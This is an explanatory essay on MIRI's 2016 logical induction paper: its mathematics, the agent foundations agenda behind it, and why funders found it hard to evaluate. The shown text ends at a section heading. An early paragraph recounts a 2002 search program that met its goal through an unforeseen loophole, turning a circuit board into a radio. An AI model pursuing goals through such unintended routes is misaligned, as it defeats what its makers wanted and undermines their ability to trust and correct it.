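# Logical induction as evidence for funding agent foundations research

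## What was the research, and why was it hard for funders to judge?

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in September 2016. MIRI does research meant to keep future artificial intelligence (AI) from harming people. It is funded by donations, and the paper soon became an example of what those donations could pay for. Open Philanthropy (2017), then MIRI's largest institutional funder and now called Coefficient Giving, cited a very positive expert review of the work as a main reason for a $3.75 million grant. How much a funder can learn about a research programme from one mathematical result depends partly on what the programme set out to do.

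### MIRI and its agenda

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Open Philanthropy, explaining an earlier and smaller grant in 2016, wrote that the institute spent several years mainly writing about the dangers of AI and co-hosting a conference, and turned to technical research only in 2013, when it took its present name. MIRI was still small in autumn 2016, when it reported in a fundraising post that it had a budget of about $1.75 million, up from $950,000 two years before, and seven technical research staff, with another seven people on contract.

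Most of their work followed an agenda that Nate Soares, who later became MIRI's executive director, and Benya Fallenstein laid out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They asked how to build a system that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to ensure that the system will let its programmers correct their mistakes. Of the three questions, reliability had the most problems they thought they could already work on, and they called this part of the agenda "highly reliable agent designs", or HRAD. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. The aim of HRAD research is a complete and principled description of how such a system should reason and decide, including in situations its programmers never imagined.

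Soares and Fallenstein's motivating example was a 2002 experiment in which a program that searched for circuit designs had to make an oscillator. It found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, which nobody had thought to forbid. Soares and Fallenstein argued that for a system cleverer than its makers, extensive testing and a gut feeling that the good behaviour will continue are not enough. The makers also need a formal statement of the problem the system is meant to solve, and an account of why the system solves it. The account has to wait until such systems exist, but they thought work on the formal statement could begin at once.

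HRAD covered four topics: how an agent can model a world that it is part of, how it should choose between actions, how it can reason about successors more intelligent than itself, and how it should handle "logical uncertainty", the topic that logical induction addresses. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls HRAD "one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches" in AI safety.

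### Uncertainty about a digit of π

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a computer whose program the observer knows. The observer may be unsure what the program will output because its input depends on a coin toss they didn't see. This is empirical uncertainty, and only looking at the coin will remove it. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the observer needs no more information about the outside world and is unsure only because the calculation is long. The paper calls this logical uncertainty, which the observer can remove by thinking for longer.

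Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7. Before doing the calculation, it is sensible to give φ a probability of about 10%, because there are ten possible digits and no quick way to guess which one it is. Standard probability theory does not allow this. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If φ is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, and in the logician's sense of "implies" every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. So Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ), and since Pr(1 + 1 = 2) is 1, Pr(φ) must also be 1. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so Pr(φ) must be 0.

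Anyone who followed the laws of probability exactly would therefore already know every digit of π, along with every other logical consequence of their beliefs. This assumption is called logical omniscience, and it matters well beyond arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Probability theory can represent uncertainty about which contraption is in the box, but not the uncertainty of someone who knows exactly which contraption it is and still cannot work out where the ball will land.

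Garrabrant and colleagues trace the difficulty to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. One repair is to require that B be at least as probable as A only after someone has proved that A implies B. Several writers had proposed versions of this, but it doesn't determine what probability to assign before the proof arrives, which is what one wanted to know. Another is to start with a rough set of probabilities and update it on each new theorem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* why that goes wrong. An extension of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so a reasoner of this kind has no single correct hypothesis to converge on. Its beliefs swing back and forth as proofs come in instead of settling. In January 2015, Soares and Fallenstein wrote, in the abstract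 that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces, that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists".

Part of the trouble was that people wanted at least two things from such a theory. It should respect logical relations, so that if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to no more than 1, even while both are undecided. It should also respect observed patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π is as confident that a distant digit is a 5 as that it is a 3. Soares announced a method for each in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016). These simple methods turned out not to combine, and he later wrote that MIRI was far more interested in this conflict than in either algorithm. Logical induction came out of the attempt to reconcile them. It is based on the condition that, roughly, no efficient strategy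 for betting against the reasoner's probabilities should make unlimited profit at limited risk.

### Why MIRI thought this mattered for safe AI

The connection between digits of π and dangerous machines is not obvious, and Soares had to explain it when Open Philanthropy sent several MIRI papers to reviewers. One reviewer took MIRI to believe that reliable AI would reason much as a theorem-prover does. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that practical advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". He argued that any AI with general abilities will face problems it cannot reason through completely, and will have to act on uncertain conclusions. He thought a theory of how to do that well would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people understand in principle, and he doubted that anyone could make a very capable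 system's reasoning dependable without that understanding. MIRI studied logical sentences because mathematics already has good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7", which made them the simplest place to start.

Garrabrant and colleagues, including Soares, write that in practice reasoners usually face a mix of logical uncertainty, about what follows from the facts they have, and uncertainty about how the world is. Judging the effects of a plan, or of running a piece of software, involves both.

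MIRI did not expect anyone to run the resulting algorithms. When a reviewer objected that one of the earlier methods worked through all possible proofs and would take exponential time, Soares replied that "we're not looking for practical algorithms". He compared the method to Solomonoff induction, a 1960s scheme for ideal prediction from data that no computer can carry out, and wrote that a doubly exponential running time mainly meant the method was computable, "which is progress". MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of logical induction, likewise describes the algorithm as "theoretical rather than practical".

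Soares and Fallenstein had defended this way of working with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but trees and backtracking became basic concepts of computer chess, and without them it would be hard to justify trusting a chess program's shortcuts. MIRI wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. The analogy shows that an idealisation can be useful even if nobody can run it, but it gives no reason to think that logical induction is useful. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields application had come before theory, but argued that certain theoretical insights should come first where mistakes could kill people.

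Soares guessed that he and Open Philanthropy's advisers really disagreed about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of it, and about whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrived first. No theorem about probabilities can settle either question, so a reviewer could accept all of MIRI's proofs and still think the programme was a poor use of money.

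### Deconfusion

Two years later, in a November 2018 post on MIRI's research directions, Nate Soares called the institute's goal "deconfusion", which he defined as, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700, he wrote, were just as confused. By the age of twenty he no longer was, because he had learned the coherent concepts worked out since then by Georg Cantor, who founded the modern theory of infinite sets, and other mathematicians. Once someone has done the work of becoming less confused, other people can benefit with much less effort.

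Soares applied the idea to logical induction. He said that a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down even an impractical theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical facts, and now they could. That change excited him more than any particular theorem or algorithm in the paper, which he described as an artifact of the change. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and he did not think they were supposed to.

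This aim is coherent, and the history of mathematics has examples of it. But it is awkward to fund, because someone who only feels less confused will give much the same report as someone who has become less confused.

### Why outsiders found the work hard to judge

A funder of applied research can ask to see the thing working. MIRI had no product, and Soares acknowledged in 2018 that outsiders would have to discern its progress "mostly via abstract arguments", with little demonstration. The difficulty of the mathematics was also a poor guide. Before the 2016 reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, wrote an email, parts of which went to Open Philanthropy, saying that the techniques that would eventually matter would probably have very simple cores that would make a reviewer think "Oh I could have thought of that." He added that where MIRI's proofs looked hard, its researchers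 were still flailing around. If he was right, good work would often leave a referee unimpressed, just as bad work would, making it hard for a funder to tell the two apart.

A funder also could not start from a foreseeable accident and check whether the research would prevent it. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, framed early conversations with Soares around questions such as what exactly would go wrong with an advanced system if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, but came to regard doing so as a mistake because MIRI mostly did not choose its problems by working back from specific failures. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point when they compare the research to science rather than engineering, since it starts from what seems confusing and works forward without a particular failure in mind.

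Academic fields normally do some of this sorting for funders, through journals, conferences and reputations. But Soares and Fallenstein had looked for "uncrowded" problems, and few people can referee work on them. Soares described MIRI's best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", often an awkward fit for academia. A referee of one of the April 2016 papers judged it as a contribution to online learning, the branch of machine learning about predicting outcomes one after another, and thought that field's existing framework would have been sufficient. Soares answered that MIRI cared about the differences between its problem and the standard one, but admitted that the paper's notation was stranger than necessary. He later complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose message was that its authors had been confused about something and were now a little less confused.

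Open Philanthropy tried hard to overcome these difficulties. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics helped it examine five results that MIRI considered especially noteworthy, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. It still concluded that relatively few people clearly had the right background to evaluate the work. Logical induction was the hardest of the five results to judge. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked the funder to keep it confidential, so no outside academic saw it. Only Dewey and Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisers, reviewed it, after a presentation in person, and both had worked with MIRI before. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of results that favoured newer staff, partly to see what an additional hire might contribute and partly because older work might include collaborations with Christiano and raise a conflict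 of interest. Christiano had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's research. The funder suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem. That may well be so, but an outside donor could not tell whether it came from understanding the work or from sympathy with it.

MIRI's own forecasts made the reviews even harder to interpret. Asked beforehand how external reviewers would rate the April paper on logical relations, Soares put 60% on "meh" and 20% each on "good" and "bad". For its companion paper on patterns, he put only 8% on "good". The reception was indeed lukewarm. Open Philanthropy noted MIRI's position that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviews carry little information. A commenter on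 MIRI's fundraising post, whom Soares addressed as Gregory, disagreed. The commenter wrote that MIRI's output was already opaque to most donors, and that MIRI now seemed to hold that even experts could not appreciate it without long discussions with MIRI itself. To the commenter, weak research or research in the wrong direction looked like a much better explanation.

Soares blamed the gap partly on his own poor communication, and he granted that a cautious donor would be right to wait for clearer demonstrations of success. His forecasts deserve some credit, since he put them in writing before the reviews came in. But he was predicting how referees would receive the papers, and he could have been right about that under either explanation. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results private by default, and Soares said one drawback was that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether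 the work deserved support.

### Main events, April 2016 to November 2018

- 21 April 2016: MIRI announced the two papers that split logical uncertainty into separate problems.
- 6 September 2016: MIRI announced a one-year grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, its largest grant up to then.
- 12 September 2016: MIRI announced the paper "Logical Induction".
- 16 September 2016: MIRI opened its annual fundraiser, which ran to 31 October.
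- 19 September 2016: Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, presented the subject to readers of the mathematics blog *The n-Category Café*, beginning with the 10^100th digit of π.
- 12 October 2016: MIRI staff took questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a session that MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* had advertised alongside the paper and the fundraiser.
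- October 2017: Open Philanthropy followed its first grant with three years of support, worth $3.75 million.
- November 2018: Nate Soares published the post that defined deconfusion and explained MIRI's new policy of keeping most results private.

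## What does the logical induction paper prove?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable method can assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit those probabilities, under a precise definition of "exploit". They also prove that any probabilities that pass this one test have ten other properties that earlier writers had asked for separately. The test grew out of the two papers of April 2016, each of which dealt with half of the problem.

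### Two methods that did not fit together

One of the April papers was about logical relations. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities coherent if every theorem has probability 1 and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Some older methods became coherent in the limit of infinite computation. This is a weak guarantee, because such a method could assign a theorem any probability until it found a proof, and only then switch to 1.

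In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) asked for something stronger. If a program f outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever on each input, anyone can see without running it that "f(8) = 0" and "f(8) = 1" can't both be true, and the same holds for every other input. The probabilities should reflect this well before there has been time to run f.

The main condition concerns triples of sentences of which exactly one is provably true. If an efficient program can list the triples, then the probabilities assigned at stage n to the three sentences in the nth triple must add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows. An efficient program runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It follows that the theorems in an efficiently generated list get probabilities approaching 1, however fast their shortest proofs grow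 in length.

To meet the condition, they adapted a scheme Abram Demski published in 2012. In its idealised form, the scheme draws computer programs at random, with short ones more likely, and treats each program's output as a list of claims. It accepts the claims if they are consistent with those it has already accepted, and otherwise discards them and draws again. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually accepts it.

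The other April paper was about statistical patterns. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied a forecaster that must predict a sequence whose answers arrive later and later, such as one whose nth entry records whether the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7. Researchers in online learning usually judge a forecaster by its regret, which is its total error minus that of the best forecaster available for comparison.

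Regret is a bad measure when forecasters wait a long time to learn outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a series of fair coins, and forecasters must predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, all before seeing how that coin lands. The best prediction is always 50%. A forecaster who always predicts heads with certainty has a half chance of being right in every prediction about the latest coin, and those make up more than nine tenths of all predictions so far. When that happens, its total squared error is at most a tenth of the maximum possible, compared with a quarter for a forecaster who always predicts 50%. A forecaster who always predicts tails does just as well when the latest coin lands tails, so no forecaster can keep its average regret against both heading to zero.

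Their algorithm, EvOp, avoids this problem by comparing two forecasters only on a chain of predictions in which each prediction came after the answer to the previous one. If one of the available forecasters is optimal on some part of the sequence, EvOp's loss there converges to that forecaster's loss.

MIRI gave no reason why the two methods would not combine when it announced logical induction, but their designs suggest one. Demski's scheme builds up whole consistent theories but keeps no record of how often similar claims have come true, so nothing obvious moves its probability for a digit of π towards 10%. EvOp keeps a record of past success but follows a single forecaster on each question, and nothing makes its answers to related questions add up. Averaging their answers would generally spoil both properties. A betting market can address both faults, because one trader can profit from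 prices that don't add up while another profits from prices that don't match the frequencies.

### Theorems, prices and traders

Logical induction starts from a deductive process, a computable procedure that outputs a finite set of sentences each day and never removes one. The standard example is a process that, by day n, has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A community of mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database would also count as a deductive process.

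Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a 30% probability. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n. The reasoner must accept every order to buy or sell at these prices.

A trader is a strategy that specifies, for each day, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on all the prices up to and including that day's. Garrabrant and colleagues put two restrictions on traders. The first is that a trader must be efficiently computable, which means that a program can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The second, on which the whole construction depends, is that a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

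A trader can make money without any view about whether a sentence is true. For example, one trader in "Logical Induction" buys whichever of φ and "not not φ" has the lower price and sells the other, so it profits from any difference between the two prices.

### Exploitation

Traders hold shares in sentences that the deductive process has not settled and may never settle, so the definition needs a way to value such shares. Garrabrant and colleagues value them using "worlds", each of which assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence published so far true and respects the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may contain contradictions that a longer proof would expose, and the deductive process rules out such worlds as it publishes more sentences.

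A trader's net worth in a plausible world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that it risks only limited losses for unlimited possible gains.

For example, suppose a share of 1 + 1 = 2 always costs 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears on day t. Until then, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader could be down by as much as t/2 dollars. After that, every share is certainly worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

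Shares can also be profitable when no proof will settle them. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ, and shares in φ and ψ cost 20 and 30 cents respectively. Ten of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every world that remains once the process has published "φ or ψ".

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

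The logical induction criterion relaxes an old argument. Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone whose degrees of belief break them can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strong a demand for mathematics. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker who knows one logical fact the reasoner doesn't can construct such bets, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bookmaker to strategies that a program can work out in polynomial time. They count the reasoner as exploited only if the bookmaker can make unlimited profit at limited risk, so a logical inductor may well lose some money to a clever bookmaker.

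### Why the price of a digit falls to 10 cents

Suppose each of a hundred sentences states that a different far digit of π is a 7, and the market prices each sentence at 30 cents. A trader sells one share in each and collects $30. If the digits behave like random ones, about ten of the sentences are true, so the trader pays out about $10, at $1 per true sentence, and keeps about $20. If shares for later digits also sell at 30 cents, the trader can repeat this forever, and its profit has no limit. At 20 cents, the trader would still make about $10 a round. The profit disappears only as the price approaches 10 cents, and below 10 cents a trader can make money by buying instead.

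The trader has to sell shares in different digits. Selling 100 shares in a single digit has the same result on average, but the trader then either makes $30 or loses $70, depending on that digit.

Even with different digits, a trader that kept adding bets before the old ones were settled could face unlimited possible losses, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the actual proof never has more than one share's worth of bets outstanding. It waits for the deductive process to settle old bets before it places many new ones, much as EvOp waits for an answer before it counts another prediction. This makes the trader very slow, but there is no time limit on exploiting the market.

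### Why orders must be continuous

Traders react to today's prices, and the reasoner has to choose those prices with the traders' orders in mind. Without restrictions on trading strategies, a trader could exploit any price the reasoner chose. For example, logicians can construct a sentence χ that amounts to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader who could buy χ at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above would always profit. Shares bought below 50 cents would be worth $1, because χ would be true, and shares sold at 50 cents or above would be worth nothing, because χ would be false. Continuity rules out this trader, because a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

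The same reasoning finds a price between traders who disagree. Let p be the price of some sentence in dollars. One trader buys a full share when p is below 0.4, tapers off by buying (0.6 − p)/0.2 shares when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and buys nothing above that. Another sells nothing below 0.5, sells 2(p − 0.5)/0.2 shares when p is between 0.5 and 0.7, and sells two shares above that. At 50 cents the first trader orders half a share and nobody is selling. At 60 cents the second offers a full share and nobody is buying. Purchases equal sales when

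0.6 − p = 2(p − 0.5),

which gives p = 1.6/3, or about 0.533. At that price the first trader buys a third of a share and the second sells a third. If the sentence is true, the buyer gains about 16 cents and the seller loses the same amount. If it is false, the seller gains about 18 cents at the buyer's expense. Either way the two together make nothing, and the reasoner who set the price loses nothing.

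### The algorithm

The algorithm finds prices like this against every efficient trader at once. Each day it goes through four steps.

1. It lists the traders. No general test can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair made up of a program and a polynomial. It runs the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if no valid strategy has come out by then, that trader sits out the day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list, and on day n the first n take part.
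2. It caps their losses. Each trader gets many copies, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. A copy whose budget is large enough trades exactly as the original would.
3. It combines them into one large trader. The copy of the kth trader with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the algorithm adds up all the weighted orders. The weights shrink so much faster than the budgets grow that the combined trader can never lose more than $2.
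4. It looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot gain.

The third step combines the budgeted copies of infinitely many traders into a single trader. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, then so could one of its budgeted copies. The combined trader contains a fixed fraction of that copy, and a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited. The proof therefore only needs to show that the combined trader cannot exploit the market.

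For the last step, Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a solid cube of any finite dimension to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Here the cube has one dimension for each sentence the combined trader might buy or sell today, and each point is a possible list of prices. The map takes each price, adds the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), and cuts off the result at 0 and 1.

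"Logical Induction" admits that adding shares to dollars is odd, but it works. If the map leaves a list of prices unchanged, then for each sentence the combined trader either places no order, buys at $1, or sells at $0. None of these can make money in any world.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist but gives no way to calculate them. The algorithm therefore tries lists of fractions one by one until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the combined trader gains at most $1 in total. It does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does, and the prices form a logical inductor.

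### What follows from the criterion

The other theorems assume that the axioms are consistent and hold for every logical inductor, including any built in a different way. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could make unlimited money from the fault.

For every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) converges to a limit, P∞(φ), as n grows. Otherwise the price would swing forever between a lower level and a higher one, and a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The trader in the proof never holds more than one share, which limits its risk.

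The limits are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. P∞ is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute. If the axioms prove that φ and ψ cannot both be true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limits strictly between 0 and 1. Demski's 2012 method was already coherent in the limit. The result for theorems is trivial, since a program that gave every sentence probability 0 and switched to 1 whenever it found a proof would also end with every theorem at 1.

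The provability induction theorem is about a harder task, which is assigning good probabilities to sentences before their proofs arrive. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that an efficient program can write out in order. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, which means that for any margin ε > 0 there is a day N such that on every later day n the price of φₙ is above 1 − ε. If the axioms instead refute every sentence in such a sequence, the prices approach 0 in the same way.

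A program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run, and the axioms might be unable to prove the general rule. Each claim of the form "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program proves it. These claims are short and easy to write down, and from some point on, a logical inductor gives the nth claim a probability near 1 by day n, even if the run that proves it would not finish until day 2^n or much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

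A more general theorem covers relations between sentences. Suppose that exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, and it is hard to tell which. The seven prices will add up to about 3 long before anyone knows which three are true. This result implies the condition in *Inductive Coherence* and goes well beyond it.

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies achieves the other April paper's aim. It applies to an efficiently generated sequence of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences tends to p, both overall and on every infinite selection that an efficient rule could pick out, even a rule that uses the market's prices. For such a sequence, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. This is the precise version of the example with the hundred digits, where p is 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues assume without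 proof, for illustration, that remote digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense. The 10% price is temporary, since the price of each sentence goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process reaches that digit.

Calibration means that statements given a probability of 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. Suppose we have an efficiently generated sequence of sentences that the axioms prove or disprove, and we select the nth sentence if its probability on day n lies between a and b, counting it only partially if that probability is very close to a or b. Suppose also that the selection never runs out. If the proportion of true sentences in the selection converges, its limit lies between a and b. If the proportion doesn't converge, it still returns infinitely often to values arbitrarily close to some point in that range.

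In the second case, even the right probabilities can have a bad record. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and every sentence in a block depends on the same unpredictable digit. Assigning 50% to each is right, but after a block of a billion true sentences the record will look very poor, which is the same problem as with the repeated coins. Calibration is also easy to fake, because a forecaster with a poor record at 80% can improve it by also assigning 80% to a few statements it is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that no efficient rule, even one that uses the prices, can select sentences on which the prices are too high or too low on average in the long run, as long as the proportion of true sentences in the selection approaches a limit.

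### Probabilities about its own probabilities

Arithmetic can express claims about computer programs, and a logical inductor is a computer program, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own prices. One example is the claim that today's price of φₙ is between aₙ and bₙ, for an efficiently generated sequence of sentences φₙ and suitable bounds. As n grows, the price of this claim approaches 1 if today's price of φₙ is inside the bounds by at least a small margin, and 0 if it is outside them by at least that margin. The margin can shrink to zero as n grows.

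Sentences like χ show why some margin is necessary. Let χₙ be true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to p. If p is 0.8, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below, and to such traders the sentence looks about 80% likely to be true. They compare this to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely it is that "at ten tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." The claim becomes false if the person grows confident that it is true, and true if they grow confident that it is false, so their belief gets pushed towards 80%.

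There are also theorems about later prices. On day n, the expected value of the price that φₙ will have on some later day f(n) is approximately equal to today's price, and the difference shrinks to zero. A logical inductor therefore does not go on giving a sentence a low probability while expecting that probability to rise. The self-trust theorem goes further. In symbols, it states that

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × I] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[I].

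Here Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. I is 1 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is clearly above pₙ, 0 if it is not above pₙ, and a value in between in borderline cases. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero.

Dividing both sides by Eₙ[I] shows, roughly, that if we assume the price of φ will later be above p, its probability today is at least p. For example, a conjecture may look unlikely now, but if we assume it will look 95% likely next year, its probability today on that assumption is at least 95%. The borderline values of I are necessary because paradoxical sentences would make the theorem false if the threshold were sharp.

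Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic assigns a probability approaching 1, as n increases, to the claim that no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. But its probability that no contradiction has a proof of any length converges to a value below 1, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that claim.

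### The comparison with Solomonoff

Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis about the data, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Garrabrant and colleagues offer logical induction as the counterpart for logical facts. The main difference is that each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the data, whereas a trader in logical induction only needs to find one fault in the prices that all the traders have jointly produced. If φ and "not φ" together cost well under $1, a trader can buy both and profit without knowing what φ is about.

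In the limit, logical induction also applies to predicting observations, the problem that Solomonoff's method addresses. If new symbols that do not appear in the axioms are added to the language to represent a stream of observations, P∞ gives any finite stream at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. The reverse is false, because P∞ gives some positive probability to every consistent theory that a program can list, including standard set theory if it is consistent, and Solomonoff's method does not. However, these results concern P∞, which no program ever finishes computing, and they do not show that the prices on any given day are good predictions.

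### How long is eventually?

All these theorems are asymptotic: they describe behavior in the limit or after some unspecified day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if, from some day N onwards, it prices the nth sentence about right by day n, but they put no limit on N. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if you replace its prices on any finite number of days with any others. Their example sets every price to zero on the 23rd day. The criterion by itself therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day, or during the first trillion days. Alignment researchers later disagreed about how much this matters.

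No logical inductor has a computable function that gives, for every theorem and every margin ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. If it did, a program could decide whether any sentence φ is provable, which is impossible in arithmetic. The program would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a margin ε and a day past the corresponding deadline on which φ's price was still no higher than 1 − ε. One of the two searches would succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1. Time limits may still be possible for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as a subject for further work.

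"Logical Induction" does not calculate a running time for its algorithm, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices, but calls it "abysmal". To test one list of prices for m sentences, the algorithm may have to check all 2^m ways in which those sentences could be true or false, and it may have to test a great many lists. In the logical induction criterion, "efficient" applies only to the traders. The algorithm has to simulate more and more of them and then search for prices that defeat them all, so it needs far more computing power than the traders it is safe against. Admitting only faster traders, such as those that take about n² steps on day n, would give an algorithm that runs faster but misses more patterns.

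### What the paper leaves unsolved

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen features that people have wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and ten more follow from the logical induction criterion. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning, much as the consequences of the ban on Dutch books support that ban. That seems fair, since they didn't have to build in the ten properties separately. They also grant that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm achieves features that it has only in the limit.

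One of the other five properties cannot be achieved. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that as a reasoner checks more and more cases of a universal claim, its confidence in the claim should approach certainty. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. For example, even if every proof checked in Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction, the limiting probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1. The algorithm also plainly lacks another of the five, efficiency.

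A third is the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and physicists then counted the old observation in favour of the new theory. An ideal Bayesian reasoner considers every possible theory from the start and has already judged each one against all its observations, so old evidence can never make a new theory more probable. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well logical induction handles this problem.

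Desideratum 15, decision rationality, matters more for building an agent. Someone who has to choose between two plans needs good probabilities for the few claims that bear on the choice, and should stop thinking once the better plan is clear. A logical inductor cannot direct its effort this way. It works through traders and theorems in whatever order they come, so it may take a very long time to reach the claim that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address this problem.

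The last item is counterfactual reasoning. Mathematicians can say sensible things about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, even though in standard logic a contradiction implies everything. An agent that runs a fixed program has to reason in a similar way to compare its options. If its program will output a, then "the program outputs b" contradicts arithmetic, but the agent still has to ask what would happen if it did output b. Conditional probabilities do not obviously help, because they are ratios of two prices, and both prices approach zero once the deductive process has refuted the claim that the program outputs b. In its announcement, MIRI was "cautiously optimistic" that logical induction would improve the understanding of counterfactual reasoning, but none of the theorems shows which answers to such questions are right.

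## How was the result presented to donors?

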